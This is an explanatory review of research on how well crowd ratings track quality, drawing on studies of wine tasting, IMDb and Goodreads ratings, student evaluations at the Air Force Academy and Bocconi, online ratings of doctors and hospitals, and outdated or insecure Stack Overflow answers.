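Weil's finding about preference is less informative than it seems, because most of the correct answers were probably guesses. If a share p of the tasters could tell the wines apart and the rest guessed, then p + (1 − p)/3 = 0.41, so p is about 12%. The other 29 percentage points came from lucky guesses. Even if every taster who could tell the difference had preferred the better vintage, and the guessers had split evenly, only about 64% of those who answered correctly would have chosen it. The data therefore clearly show that few tasters noticed a difference, but they don't show which wine those few preferred.

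### Why a better film can have a lower average

Cinemas usually charge the same for good and bad films, so researchers can rule out price as the cause of different ratings. Bondi, Rossi and Stevens (2025), in *The Good, the Bad and the Picky*, used this to study how experienced and inexperienced viewers rate films. They analysed more than 9,000 films with over 650 million ratings on IMDb, a film website that publishes separate scores from its 1,000 most active raters. They used festival awards, nominations and professional critics' reviews as outside measures of quality.

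The most active raters gave lower scores than the average user to 98% of the films. They also tended to watch better films, giving over 5% more ratings to films with at least one award or nomination than to similar films without any. But the two groups' scores were very highly correlated, so they broadly agreed on which films were better.

Average ratings can rank films in the wrong order. Suppose lenient raters give a good film 8.0 and a weaker one 7.6, and strict raters score every film 1.5 points lower. If the strict raters are experienced viewers who make up 60% of the good film's audience but only 10% of the weaker film's, the good film averages 7.1 and the weaker one 7.45.

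| | Lenient raters' score | Strict raters' score | Strict raters' share | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better film | 8.0 | 6.5 | 60% | 7.10 |
| Weaker film | 7.6 | 6.1 | 10% | 7.45 |

Both groups rate the better film 0.4 points higher, yet its average is 0.35 points lower because more of its raters are strict. The gap in the averages equals the difference in quality minus the strictness gap times the difference in the strict raters' share, or 0.4 − 1.5 × 0.5 = −0.35. In this example, the order reverses once the shares differ by more than about 27 percentage points.

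IMDb's 1,000 most active raters can't cause such a reversal by themselves, because they can supply at most about 1.4% of the roughly 70,000 ratings that the average film in the sample received. For a reversal to occur, a much larger group of experienced viewers would have to tend to choose better films and rate them more harshly.

Bondi and colleagues looked for that tendency in 15 million ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site. They measured each user's strictness by comparing the user's ratings with the average ratings of the same films. They then raised the ratings of strict users, lowered those of generous ones, and recalculated each film's average. The new averages changed the estimates of strictness, so they repeated the process until the results stabilized. The adjusted averages correlated better with nominations and awards at festivals such as Cannes and Venice.

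The correction works only if people rate many items. If someone has rated both films in the example, her ratings show that she prefers the better one by 0.4 points, however strict she is. One dishwasher rating every twelve years shows almost nothing about how strict the rater is, so the method suits films, books and restaurants better than household appliances.

Adjusting for viewers' strictness also doesn't correct for differences in taste. The viewers of a slow, difficult film are mostly people who like such films, so their adjusted ratings don't show how everyone else would have rated it. *Alone, Together*, an economic model tested on Goodreads book ratings, predicts that this self-selection favours lower-quality and more polarising products, because only people with a strong taste for such a product will buy it despite its faults. A film's average could therefore be too low because its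 audience is strict or too high because its audience is enthusiastic.

Bondi and his co-authors suggest that the long-standing divide between critics and audiences may be partly due to how strictly each group rates. IMDb's most active raters aren't professional critics, but the researchers think the two groups may have similar tastes. If they are right, a site that published critics' and viewers' average scores side by side would show a gap for nearly every film, even though both groups would rank the films in much the same order.

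### What a prize does to a novel's ratings

A literary prize changes who reads a novel but not its text. Kovács and Sharkey (2014), in *The Paradox of Publicity*, used this to study ratings on Goodreads, where readers score and review books. They collected reviews of 64 English-language books that won or were shortlisted for prestigious prizes between 2007 and 2011, and paired each of the 32 winners with a book shortlisted for the same prize in the same year. The prizes included the Booker Prize, the National Book Award and the PEN/Faulkner Award, and the sample contained 38,817 reviews, according to the blog Mismatched Bookends (2014).

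The winners' average rating fell by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale in the two years after the award, according to the newspaper Dawn. The shortlisted books kept their high ratings. Because both books in a pair had impressed the same jury in the same year, the shortlisted book gives a reasonable idea of how the winner's rating would have changed without the prize.

Kovács and Sharkey suspected that the prize had attracted readers who wouldn't normally choose that sort of book. To check, they predicted each reader's rating of a book from that reader's past ratings of books in the same genre. Predicted ratings for winners and losers were equivalent before the announcement, but afterwards they were lower for winners (Chicago Booth Review, 2014). The prediction doesn't use the reader's opinion of the winning book, so the fall must come from a change in the readership.

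How far a novel's average rating falls after a prize also depends on how many new readers the prize brings. Alexander Manshel, who co-wrote a study of literary prizes, told WNYC Studios' *Who Cares About Literary Prizes?* that winners had an average of 98,000 Goodreads ratings, against 48,000 for high-profile novels that missed the shortlist. Some of that difference probably existed before the prize. But if a prize doubled a novel's readership, and the first readers gave it 4.0 on average, the new readers would have to average 3.5 to lower the overall average by a quarter of a point.

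The researchers also proposed that some readers judge a book more harshly once it becomes popular. The prize's negative effect disappeared when their statistical model allowed for both the change in readers' tastes and the rise in popularity. But popularity itself may not have annoyed readers. A prize raises a book's popularity and readers' expectations at about the same time, so adjusting for popularity may also remove the effect of expectations. Meister and Reinholtz gave raised expectations as the likely reason Airbnb hosts received lower ratings after earning a quality badge, and the same could be true of novels.

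Differences in average rating between a prizewinner and an ordinary thriller reflect their audiences as well as the books. Most of the thriller's readers chose it because they like thrillers, while many of the prizewinner's readers chose it because of the prize.

### Mistakes or different tastes

When critics favour one item and the crowd another, the crowd may be wrong, meaning that its members would prefer the critics' choice if they tried both. Or the two groups may want different things, and each group's scores may be a good guide for its own members.

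A blind tasting could show whether Vivino's crowd scores mislead ordinary drinkers or reflect tastes that differ from critics'. Researchers could pick pairs of wines in which Vivino users favour one and critics the other, serve both unlabelled to ordinary drinkers, and ask which they prefer, then repeat the test on another day with the glasses in a different order. If most drinkers kept choosing the critics' wine, the crowd's average would have misled them. If they kept choosing the Vivino favourite, drinkers and critics would have different tastes. If their choices changed between days, they probably couldn't tell the wines apart, and it would hardly matter to them which score they followed.

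The evidence suggests that crowds and critics disagree for different reasons on different goods. Goldstein and colleagues came closest to this test, and found that untrained tasters did not share trained tasters' apparent liking for more expensive wine. This suggests that their tastes differ, at least for wine under $15, although price is only a rough stand-in for critics' opinions. The film data suggest a mistake in how the ratings were averaged, since strict and lenient viewers largely liked the same films. Vivino users and critics partly judged the same Bordeaux at different ages, so they could disagree even if they shared the same tastes and both judged well.

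Members of the crowd also differ in taste. Rosenbusch and Korthals (2026), in *Are Some Books Better Than Others?*, analysed 624,320 book reviews and found that a professionally published book's average response did not predict how much a randomly chosen reader would enjoy it. If that holds generally, a novel's 4.2-star average is little help in predicting whether a particular reader will enjoy it, even if critics agree with the rating.

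Separate averages for people with similar tastes may be more useful. In the *Beyond the Stars* experiment, when tastes differed, overall ratings shifted earnings toward whichever type of buyer the early ratings happened to favour. Average earnings rose when buyers saw only ratings from their own type. The same comparison could be made with real ratings. If averages from readers with similar histories predict a person's enjoyment much better than the overall average, taste explains much of the disagreement. Otherwise, if they predict it no better, the cause is more likely random error or something that affects all readers alike.

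A blind tasting alone can't show whether ordinary drinkers' preferences would change with more experience. Goldstein and his co-authors left open whether training changes people's preferences or people take wine courses because they already taste wine differently. To find out, researchers could randomly assign some beginners to a wine course and compare their blind preferences a year later with those of the beginners who didn't take it. The tasting would have to be blind because a course also teaches people which labels they are supposed to admire.

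## Ratings of teachers, doctors and hospitals compared with outcomes

A calculus student can tell by the end of the course whether the lectures were clear, but not whether they prepared her for next year's engineering courses. A patient knows at once whether the nurses were kind, but may never learn whether the surgeon was better than average. Researchers who compare ratings of such services with later outcomes have to adjust for differences between the people who use them. If able students seek out popular professors, those students will do well later even if the teaching was ordinary.

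### Random assignment at the US Air Force Academy

Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying 10,534 students who attended the US Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007. Students there can't choose who teaches their core courses. The registrar divides each course into sections of about 20 students, spreading the women across sections first, then the male recruited athletes, and then everyone else at random. All sections of introductory calculus follow the same syllabus and sit the same exams. The professors share the marking, with one marking question 1 for every student and another marking question 2, so a lenient professor can't raise her own students' scores. Students who had a poor calculus professor must still take later courses that build on calculus, such as physics and aeronautics, so they don't drop out of the comparison.

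Carrell and West checked whether students had been assigned to sections at random. For each calculus section, they drew 10,000 random groups of the same size from the students enrolled in the course and compared the groups' academic ability with the section's. Only 4 of their 160 tests rejected random assignment at the 5% level, fewer than the 8 or so expected by chance.

They also tested whether a student's professor in a later course appeared to affect her earlier calculus score, which is impossible, and found no effect. When Jesse Rothstein ran the same kind of test on ordinary schools, fifth-grade teachers appeared to have large effects on their pupils' fourth-grade scores, because some teachers had received stronger pupils than others. A researcher studying ratings without random assignment can make the same mistake and credit a popular teacher with the ability of the students she attracts.

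The researchers then estimated how much each calculus professor had raised her students' marks, first in calculus and then in later courses. A professor one standard deviation better than average raised marks by about 5% of a standard deviation in either case. Student evaluations had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the professors' effects on calculus marks and −0.31 with their effects on later marks. By the formula given earlier, the better-rated of two professors had the larger effect on calculus marks about 62% of the time and on later marks about 40% of the time. The professor with the lowest estimated effect on later marks had the sixth-best evaluations. Students' ratings of how much they had learned followed the same pattern.

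Students of less experienced professors did better in calculus but worse afterwards than students of more experienced professors. Carrell and West suggest that newer professors may teach more closely to the exam, which all the professors see in advance, while experienced ones cover the subject more broadly. They also mention that students with low calculus marks may work harder later to make up for them, which would make a weak professor seem to have taught lasting skills. Random assignment can't rule this out, because the extra effort is a result of having had that professor.

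The negative link between ratings and later marks is also less certain than the positive link with calculus marks. Carrell and West's model directly estimates how professors' effects on calculus marks and on later marks vary together, implying a correlation of about −0.15 with a confidence interval that includes zero and positive values. But the researchers compared the evaluations with best guesses for individual professors, and the guesses for the two effects have a rank correlation of −0.68. A likely reason is that a section with unusually strong students does well both in calculus and afterwards, by almost the same amount. This makes a professor's overall effect hard to estimate, but largely cancels out of the difference between the two effects. The guesses therefore mostly reflect that difference, and a professor with a high guess for calculus tends to get a low one for later courses.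 Even if well-rated professors raised calculus marks and had no effect on later marks, the guesses would still show a negative link between ratings and later marks.

The safer conclusion is that evaluations tracked calculus marks but didn't identify the professors whose students did better later. In an earlier version of the paper that covered more subjects, Carrell and West likewise called evaluations poor predictors of achievement in follow-on courses.

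### Bocconi University and the choice of outcome

Other evidence supports a negative link. In *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2011) studied Bocconi University in Italy, which also randomly assigned students to teachers in compulsory courses with fixed syllabuses. They measured teachers' effectiveness only by their students' performance in later coursework. The gap in later performance between students of the best and worst teachers was about 43% of a standard deviation. The more effective teachers received lower evaluations.

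In the published version, Braga and colleagues explain this by assuming that students rate how satisfied they were with a course. A demanding teacher may prepare students better but make the term less pleasant, so students rate the course lower. In support, they found that evaluations also varied with the weather, which is unrelated to teaching quality. Users who give an AI assistant's reply a thumbs-up may also be rating the experience before they know whether the advice was good.

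Later marks aren't a complete measure of teaching either. In *The Academic and Labor Market Returns of University Professors*, the same three economists linked Bocconi's records to Italian tax data and found that teachers' effects on academic achievement were only mildly correlated with their effects on earnings. A university that wanted to reward good teaching would have to choose which effect to count, and students' ratings might track one better than the other.

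### Why small studies showed a stronger link

Universities had long relied on more favourable evidence. In 1981 the education researcher Peter Cohen combined 68 studies of courses in which several sections took the same exam, and found an average correlation of 0.43 between a section's rating of its teacher and its exam results. Later researchers cited his paper hundreds of times as proof that students learn more from highly rated teachers.

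Uttl, White and Wong Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, went back to the original studies and found that many were tiny. More than a third of the studies Cohen used had ten or fewer sections, and some had only five. A correlation calculated from five points depends heavily on chance. In 1953, for example, Bendig published two studies of introductory psychology, each with five sections, that found correlations of 0.89 and −0.80.

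Journals are more likely to publish statistically significant results, and small studies need very large correlations to reach significance. The threshold at the 5% level is about 0.88 with 5 sections, 0.63 with 10, 0.36 with 30 and 0.14 with 190. If the true correlation were 0.1, every small study that reached significance would have greatly exaggerated it. Cohen increased this bias by giving every study equal weight, so a study with 5 sections counted as much as one with 75.

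Uttl and his co-authors collected 97 studies of the correlation between student ratings and learning. The three largest, all in economics, had 190, 119 and 85 sections and found correlations of 0.04, −0.26 and −0.09. The next two, with 82 and 75 sections, found correlations of 0.21 and 0.29. To correct for the small studies, the researchers measured how correlations changed with study size and extrapolated to a study of unlimited size.

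| Studies included | Average correlation | Corrected for small-study effects |
|---|---|---|
| All 97 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| The 34 that adjusted for students' prior ability | 0.16 | −0.06 |

The second row matters more because almost none of these studies randomly assigned students to sections, so popular teachers may have attracted stronger students. Adjusting for earlier grades or test scores removes some of this bias but can't account for unmeasured motivation, whereas random assignment deals with both.

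The correction could be too severe if small studies differ from large ones for reasons other than publication. For example, the teachers in small studies may have varied more in skill. High correlations are also hard to find in this kind of study because a section's average exam score depends mostly on its students. Based on Carrell and West's estimates, even ratings that measured calculus professors' effects perfectly would correlate at only about 0.21 with the average scores of sections of 20 students. In the later courses, where professors differed more, the limit would be about 0.54.

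These limits only partly explain why the correlation is near zero. The corrected figure of −0.06 has a confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.07, and even the top of that range is only a third of the lower limit and about an eighth of the higher one. Student evaluations may still help a professor learn that her lectures are hard to hear, but they are a poor basis for deciding whom to promote.

### Online ratings of doctors

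Patients usually choose their doctors or go where another doctor sends them, so the data on doctors are open to the selection bias that the Air Force Academy avoids. *Online physician ratings fail to predict actual performance on measures of quality* (Daskivich, Houman and colleagues, 2017) compared online ratings of 78 specialists with scores for clinical performance in their specialties, reviews by primary care doctors and reviews by administrators. None of these three assessments correlated strongly with the online ratings. The ratings came from Healthgrades, Yelp, Vitals, RateMDs and UCompareHealthCare, according to the trade publication Healthcare Dive.

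Becker's Hospital Review reports that between 5% and 32% of the doctors in the bottom quarter for clinical performance were also in the bottom quarter for ratings, depending on the site. A quarter of the 78 doctors is about 19, so these percentages probably represent between one and six people. Chance alone would produce about five. A patient who avoided the worst-rated specialists would therefore have avoided few of the worst performers.

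The sites agreed with one another, and the researchers concluded that the ratings all measure the same thing, which is unrelated to performance. That may be punctuality and staff, which explained most of the variation in RateMDs ratings in an earlier study described in *Social Media and Rating Sites as Tools to Understanding Quality of Care*, a review of the literature. But the same study found that doctors with better ratings tended to have better credentials and malpractice records. Daskivich and his co-authors studied only 78 doctors, too few to reliably detect a correlation below about 0.22, so a correlation as weak as the 0.18 for Amazon products remains possible.

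*The Validity of Online Patient Ratings of Physicians* (McGrath, Priestley and colleagues, 2018) compared patients' ratings with peer review, using 223,715 reviews of 41,104 doctors in ten large American cities. Of these doctors, 1,142 were on "America's Top Doctors", a list compiled through peer review. Their ratings were no different from the other doctors' overall, but differed in family medicine, internal medicine, paediatrics and allergy. Peer review has its own bias, since doctors may nominate colleagues who are well known or went to the same medical school.

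Deaths after surgery are a more objective outcome. *Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care* (Okike, Peter-Bibb and colleagues, 2016) compared heart surgeons' online ratings with their death rates within 30 days of coronary bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were, in five American states that publish these rates. *Web-Based Physician Ratings for California Physicians on Probation* reports that the study found no correlation. This may be partly because death rates for single surgeons are unreliable. If a surgeon's true rate is 2% and she performs 100 operations, her recorded rate has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so an excellent surgeon can easily look average. Even accurate ratings would therefore correlate weakly with these death rates.

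### Hospital ratings, deaths and readmissions

Several studies have found that hospitals' death rates, which cover many more patients than a surgeon's, are related to patients' ratings. Greaves and colleagues compared ratings on England's NHS Choices website with hospital records and found that better-rated hospitals had lower death and infection rates. Ratings were also related to readmissions. Ratings of family doctors' practices were only weakly related to clinical quality.

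In the United States, Bardach and colleagues (2013) found that hospitals' Yelp ratings correlated with a national survey of patients' experiences. This agreement between two groups of patients is useful because Yelp reviewers are not a random sample, but it doesn't show that either group can recognise good medical care.

*Wisdom of the Experts Versus Opinions of the Crowd* (Ramasubramanian, Joshi and Krishnan, 2022) compared the Google ratings of 2,619 American hospitals with official star ratings from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs public health insurance for older people. The hospitals averaged 179 Google ratings each. The correlation between the Google and official ratings was about 0.23, which corresponds to a pairwise agreement of about 57%, the same as de Langhe's figure for Amazon ratings and laboratory tests.

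The official rating combines five component scores. The researchers estimated how much each rating would change if one component improved by a unit and the others stayed the same, allowing for the hospital's size and type.

| Component | Change in Google rating | Change in official rating |
|---|---|---|
| Patient experience | 1.14 | 1.94 |
| Timeliness and effectiveness of care | 0.49 | 2.25 |
| Mortality | 0.20 | 2.24 |
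| Safety of care | 0.05 | 1.99 |
| Readmission | −0.04 | 2.26 |

Higher scores mean better care, so a better mortality score means fewer deaths. The last two Google figures are not statistically distinguishable from zero. Patient experience has by far the largest effect on Google ratings, but its official score comes from patient surveys, so it is not an independent measure of quality. The link with mortality is more interesting because it remains when patient experience is held constant. However, a one-unit improvement in the mortality score raises the official rating about eleven times as much as the Google rating.

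Patients probably notice some of what keeps people alive, such as whether a nurse comes when called, whether the ward is clean and how long a test takes. Emmert, Meszmer and Schlesinger (2018), in *A cross-sectional study assessing the association between online ratings and clinical quality*, sorted 1,000 RateMDs reviews of American hospitals by topic. Of these, 143 mentioned cleanliness, 127 mentioned waiting times and 83 described unintended consequences of treatment. None of those 83 gave five stars. Patients are less likely to know about credence qualities, such as whether a surgeon's complication rate is unusual or whether a second admission could have been avoided.

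But Emmert and his co-authors found little evidence of such knowledge in the clinical data. They compared the reviews with 29 clinical measures and found significant associations with 13, none with a correlation stronger than 0.143. Higher ratings went with better care on 8 of the 13 measures and with worse care on the other 5. Chance would produce only one or two significant results in 29, so the ratings were related to something, but the mixed directions make it hard to say what. The study also used single reviews, 200 at each star level, which are much noisier than an average of 179.

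Of the outcomes studied, readmissions have the least consistent link with consumer ratings. Under the official scoring method used until 2021, hospitals with better readmission scores had slightly lower Google ratings, but this link disappeared under the revised method. Consumer ratings tracked readmissions slightly better for skilled nursing facilities, which care for patients after they leave hospital. *Association of Online Consumer Reviews of Skilled Nursing Facilities* reported that 22.8% of patients at the worst-reviewed facilities returned to hospital within 30 days, compared with 21.9% at the best-reviewed, a difference of about one readmission for every 110 patients. The gap between facilities with the lowest and highest official ratings was larger, at 23.4% compared with 21.8%.

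None of these studies randomly assigned patients to hospitals, so part of the link between reviews and deaths could come from differences between patients that the official death rates don't adjust for. A hospital in a prosperous suburb may have healthier patients and a newer building, which would improve both its death rate and its reviews. Ramasubramanian and colleagues adjusted for hospital size, ownership, teaching status and rural location, but not for local incomes. Deaths may also lower ratings directly, if bereaved relatives leave one-star reviews.

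Emergency patients could provide a test closer to the Air Force Academy's. When two hospitals are equally near, the choice may depend on which ambulance crew is on duty, not on the patient's condition or preferences. If patients taken to the better-rated hospital survived more often, differences between patients could not explain it. The test would not show whether reviewers had recognised good treatment, because a well-run hospital may have both clean wards and competent surgeons, and reviewers may have been rating the wards. The rating would help someone choosing a hospital either way, but a hospital that improved its rating by repainting the wards would not save more patients.

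## Accepted and upvoted answers on Stack Overflow that were outdated or wrong

On the website Stack Overflow, programmers answer each other's questions, usually with a short piece of code, or snippet, that others can copy. Researchers can check a snippet more directly than they can assess a novel or a surgeon, because they can run it, look up whether the functions it uses still exist, or compare it with known security rules.

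An answer's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, and whoever wrote the answer earns 10 reputation points for each upvote. Only the person who asked the question can mark an answer as accepted, and they can choose just one. According to Fischer, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, a user needs 15 points to vote up but 125 to vote down. Novices therefore often can't lower an answer's score when code they copied from it fails, and visitors without an account can't vote at all.

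Votes don't expire. If 300 people upvoted an answer in 2010 and a software update broke its code in 2014, the answer still has those 300 votes, while a correct answer written in 2015 starts at zero. The accepted mark also stays unless the asker moves it, and an asker whose problem is solved has little reason to. Search engines can also slow the shift to newer answers. An experienced answerer complained in a survey that "old answers have high Google rank so that is what people see first".

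### Answers that readers reported as obsolete

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, searched comments for "deprecated", "outdated", "obsolete" and "out of date" to find answers that readers had called out of date. They dropped cases where the same word appeared in the question or an answer, because the whole discussion might then be about old software. This left 52,177 answer threads (answers with their comments) from a copy of the site's data published in August 2017. The researchers checked 669 of them by hand against documentation and other evidence and found that 167 (25%) were false alarms, such as a comment that PHP was changing fast and a feature might one day disappear.

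The search found only answers that somebody had flagged in a comment, so it doesn't measure what share of all answers is obsolete. The 52,177 threads make up about 0.2% of the site's 23 million answers at the time, and the true share is probably much higher. *Broken External Links on Stack Overflow* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2020) reports that 14.2% of nearly 12 million tested links to other websites no longer worked, but that readers had pointed this out in comments on only about 1.6% of the affected posts. If readers flagged obsolete answers equally rarely, Zhang's roughly 39,000 genuine cases would mean about 2.4 million obsolete answers, or a tenth of the total. This is a guess, since readers may be less bothered by a dead link than by code that fails.

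Commenters flagged 58.4% of the answers as obsolete within 24 hours, so Zhang and his co-authors concluded that more than half were probably already obsolete when posted. In one case, someone recommended a component of Microsoft's .NET software, and another user replied three minutes later that it was obsolete and named its replacement. Anyone who voted for an answer like that was voting for advice that was already outdated.

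The 58.4% is a share of all the threads, including the false alarms. If every false alarm came on the first day, the share among genuine cases would be about 45%, and if none did, it would be about 78%. The figure also depends on when people comment. The asker and rival answerers read a new answer closely on its first day, but an answer that becomes obsolete six years later may have no reader willing to point it out. Answers that became obsolete slowly are therefore probably under-represented.

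The researchers examined what happened after comments on 669 answers they had confirmed were obsolete. Users updated 20.5% of them and added a new answer to the same question in another 6.3% of cases, taking 118 days on average. Comments gave an up-to-date solution for 44.8% of the obsolete answers, but a reader who looked only at the score and the code would have missed it.

Accepted answers made up 44.1% of the flagged threads. They were somewhat more likely than other answers to be edited after the warning (30.7% against 24.8%), though some of those edits were unrelated to it. The researchers found no case in which the asker moved the accepted mark to a newer answer. That is surprising in such a large sample, since askers can move the mark, and the public data may not preserve every change. Even so, the accepted mark seems to change more slowly in response to new information than anything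 else on the page.

Zhang and his co-authors classed 63.8% of the obsolete answers as legacy, meaning that they still worked for people with older software or that a better method had appeared. The rest no longer worked. Someone maintaining a ten-year-old program may need an answer that a beginner should avoid, and a single score can't reflect its value to both.

The same researchers also ran a check that didn't rely on comments. Internet protocols are defined in numbered documents called RFCs, and each new RFC names any older one that it replaces. Of 21,591 answers that mentioned RFCs, 10,793 referred to one that had since been replaced, and users had updated only 611 of them, or 5.7%. A replaced RFC may differ only slightly from its successor, so many of these answers probably still gave sound advice. But the low rate suggests that the 20.5% update rate for flagged answers is high for the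 site, because someone had already pointed out the problem in those cases.

### Python versions and copied code

The programming language Python allows a sharper test of ageing because version 3, released in 2008, deliberately broke compatibility with version 2. For example, `print "hello"` works in Python 2 but is an error in Python 3. In *Unveiling Python Version Compatibility Challenges in Code Snippets on Stack Overflow*, Yang, Kanda and colleagues took the highest-scoring answer to each Python question, provided its score was positive. They called these the "good answers", though only some were accepted answers. They then tested whether each of the 1,376,571 snippets in these answers would compile in Python 2.7 and in versions 3.5 to 3.8.

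| Result | Share of snippets |
|---|---|
| Compiled in all five versions | 54.9% |
| Compiled in some versions but not others | 13.1% |
| Compiled in none | 32.0% |

The snippets that compiled in none of the tested Python versions were often fragments or weren't Python at all, so they are weak evidence of ageing. Excluding them raises the share with a version problem from 13.1% to about 19%. Only about 20% of the snippets that specifically needed Python 2 or Python 3 were accurately labelled with that version in the question's tags or the answer's text.

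Code can compile in both Python 2 and Python 3 but give different results. For example, dividing 5 by 2 gives 2 in Python 2 and 2.5 in Python 3. A snippet affected by this change could still count as compatible, so the 13.1% figure understates the problem in this respect. The researchers didn't test lower-scoring answers, so we can't tell from their data whether highly voted answers were more or less compatible than the rest. Their data do show that a high score doesn't guarantee that code will run on a current version of Python.

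Code can also be outdated on the day someone posts it. Programmers sometimes answer a question by copying code from an open-source project, which anyone may read and reuse. The project's developers keep fixing bugs, but the copy on Stack Overflow stays the same. Chaiyong Ragkhitwetsagul and his co-authors used software that detects copied code to trace Java snippets in accepted answers back to such projects. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary of the study, 66% of the copied snippets were outdated. Most code on the site is probably not copied this way, so the share of all accepted answers with this fault must be much smaller.

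*Awareness and Experience of Developers to Outdated and License-Violating Code* (Ragkhitwetsagul, Krinke and Oliveto, 2017), a companion survey, asked 201 high-reputation answerers what they did about outdated code. In the group with the highest reputations, 61% had been warned that code in one of their answers was out of date, compared with 47% in the group below. More than half of those warned said they frequently fixed the code, but about 19% said they rarely or never did. The average answerer probably does less, since these respondents cared enough about the site to earn thousands of points and answer a questionnaire about it.

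The researchers also surveyed 89 people who used the site to solve programming problems, and 66% had run into trouble after reusing its code. 56% never reported the problems on Stack Overflow. The sample was small and came partly from the first author's Facebook contacts. If the findings are roughly right, many of the people best placed to correct an answer's score don't do so.

### Security audits

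A security flaw is harder to notice than code that won't run. When a phone app connects to a bank, the bank's server presents a digital certificate, which the app checks to confirm that the server is genuine. If the certificate isn't set up properly, the check fails and the programmer sees an error. One popular answer on Stack Overflow replaces the check with a function that does nothing, so the app accepts every certificate. The error disappears and the app works, but anyone who controls the Wi-Fi network can now pretend to be the bank and read the traffic. A programmer who upvotes this answer is truthfully reporting that it solved her problem.

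Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017), in *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, collected the security-related code in answers about Android. Two reviewers labelled 1,360 different snippets as secure or insecure, and a third settled disagreements. Code was insecure if, for example, it accepted any certificate, had an encryption key written into it, or used an RSA encryption key shorter than 2,048 bits. If a snippet's safety depended on a value the programmer would fill in later, the reviewers counted it as secure.

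The researchers labelled 420 snippets, or 30.9%, as insecure. That share rises to about 41% after excluding the 342 snippets that had no bearing on security but were counted as secure. Insecure code made up 277 of 431 snippets for secure connections and 159 of 189 for symmetric encryption, where the same key encrypts and decrypts the data, but only 14 of 392 for message digests, which are short fingerprints of a file or message.

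The researchers then searched 1.3 million free Android apps for matching code. Insecure snippets from the site appeared in 196,403 apps, and one of them, the function that accepts every certificate, appeared in 180,388. Most of the matches, though, were with code from questions rather than answers. Question code appeared in 198,347 apps and answer code in 40,786, with some apps containing both. Code in a question has no accepted mark, and its score is meant to reflect how well the asker researched the problem. The matches therefore show that insecure code from the site is widespread, but they aren't good evidence that votes or acceptance misled the people who copied it. Some app developers may also have found the same code elsewhere.

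The study's comparison of scores is hard to use. Secure answers averaged 4.8 points and insecure ones 4.4, but insecure answers averaged 15.5 with a security warning and 6.2 without one. Two groups with those averages can't combine to average 4.4, so the figures must come from different sets of answers or contain an error. The higher score of answers with warnings also doesn't show that warnings attract votes, because an answer with more readers gets more of both.

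### Whether votes and acceptance predicted safety

Fischer and colleagues tested this in a 2019 audit. They extracted 25,855 snippets that seemed to involve security from answers about Java, the programming language most Android apps used at the time. That was too many to read, so they kept only those that appeared on the site more than once in similar form, reasoning that programmers were more likely to come across them. They labelled the remaining 8,690 snippets by hand, using rules much like those used in 2017, and counted an answer as insecure if any of its snippets was. Of the 1,429 answers, 644 (45%) were insecure. Among answers about secure internet connections, 70% were insecure.

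| | Secure answers | Insecure answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5 | 14 |
| Accepted by the asker | 38% | 37% |
| Average views of the discussion | 18,713 | 36,580 |
| Average reputation of the author | 18,654 | 14,678 |

Insecure answers had nearly three times the average score of secure ones, but a few very popular answers caused most of that difference. A rank test, which in effect compares every secure answer with every insecure one and counts how often each has the higher score, found no significant difference (p = 0.97). Given the sample sizes, the chance that the secure answer had the higher score was within about three percentage points of 50%. The scores were therefore no better than chance at identifying secure answers, whereas De Langhe found that Amazon ratings agreed with laboratory tests 57% of the time, which is slightly better than chance.

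Acceptance did no better. Of the 536 accepted answers, 45% were insecure, the same share as among the answers that weren't accepted.

This audit compared answers to different questions, a weakness the Amazon studies avoided by comparing similar products, as De Langhe did with air filters. A question about a common connection error might attract 200,000 readers and one about a rare encryption setting only 500, so their answers' scores would differ for reasons unrelated to quality. The insecure answers were in discussions with nearly twice as many views, which may explain part of their higher average score. Readers choose among answers on the same page, but the data don't show whether the more secure of two answers to the same question tends to have more votes.

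Reputation was a slightly better guide to security than the researchers suggest. They warn readers not to trust it, and users who posted secure answers differed little overall in reputation from those who posted insecure ones. But of the 208 answers from users with at least 20,000 points, whom the site calls trusted users, 34% were insecure, compared with 47% of the other answers. That rate is still far too high for anyone to copy a trusted user's code unchecked. Users can also earn reputation in any subject. One Android expert with 17,700 points, in the top 2% of the site, had posted nine insecure snippets, apparently without realising it.

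Some of these answers broke no rule known when people voted for them. The audit judged answers from 2008 to 2017 by the same rules. Of the 17 insecure answers from 2008 and 2009, 10 relied on the hash function MD5 or version 1.0 of the connection protocol TLS, whose practical failure the audit dates to 2011 and 2012. The votes for those 10 became misleading later, like the votes for Python 2 code. Another 6 contained code that accepted all certificates, which was never safe. Knowledge also spread slowly, since the number of answers suggesting MD5 peaked in 2014, although the paper dates a major attack that exploited it to 2012.

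Both audits applied their rules to the code itself, regardless of whether it caused harm. A snippet that turns off the certificate check breaks the rule even on a developer's test machine, where it poses little danger. The audits are best read as estimates of how often copied code would be dangerous in a finished product.

### The replication with newer data

Stack Overflow's users keep editing posts, so findings from one copy of the site's data may not hold for a later one. In *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, Jallow and Bugiel (2025) repeated six earlier studies with newer data and found significantly different results for four of them. Results did not change significantly for the other two, the 2017 Android audit and a follow-up by some of the same researchers. Jallow and Bugiel suggest that errors in encryption code tend to remain because finding and fixing them takes specialists. Evaluators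 at the conference that published the paper reran its code and data and gave it their badge for reproduced results.

One of the four concerned DICOS, a tool Hong and co-authors built to find insecure code. DICOS compares the first and latest versions of an answer and looks for changes in functions that affect security, in the order in which code runs, and in security words in the surrounding text. If it finds at least two of these three kinds of change, it labels the answer insecure, on the assumption that someone was fixing a flaw. Hong and co-authors had used the tool to test whether accepted answers were safer.

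| | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers labelled insecure | 1.67% | 7.72% |
| Other answers labelled insecure | 1.99% | 6.61% |
| Precision of the tool | 91% | 11% |

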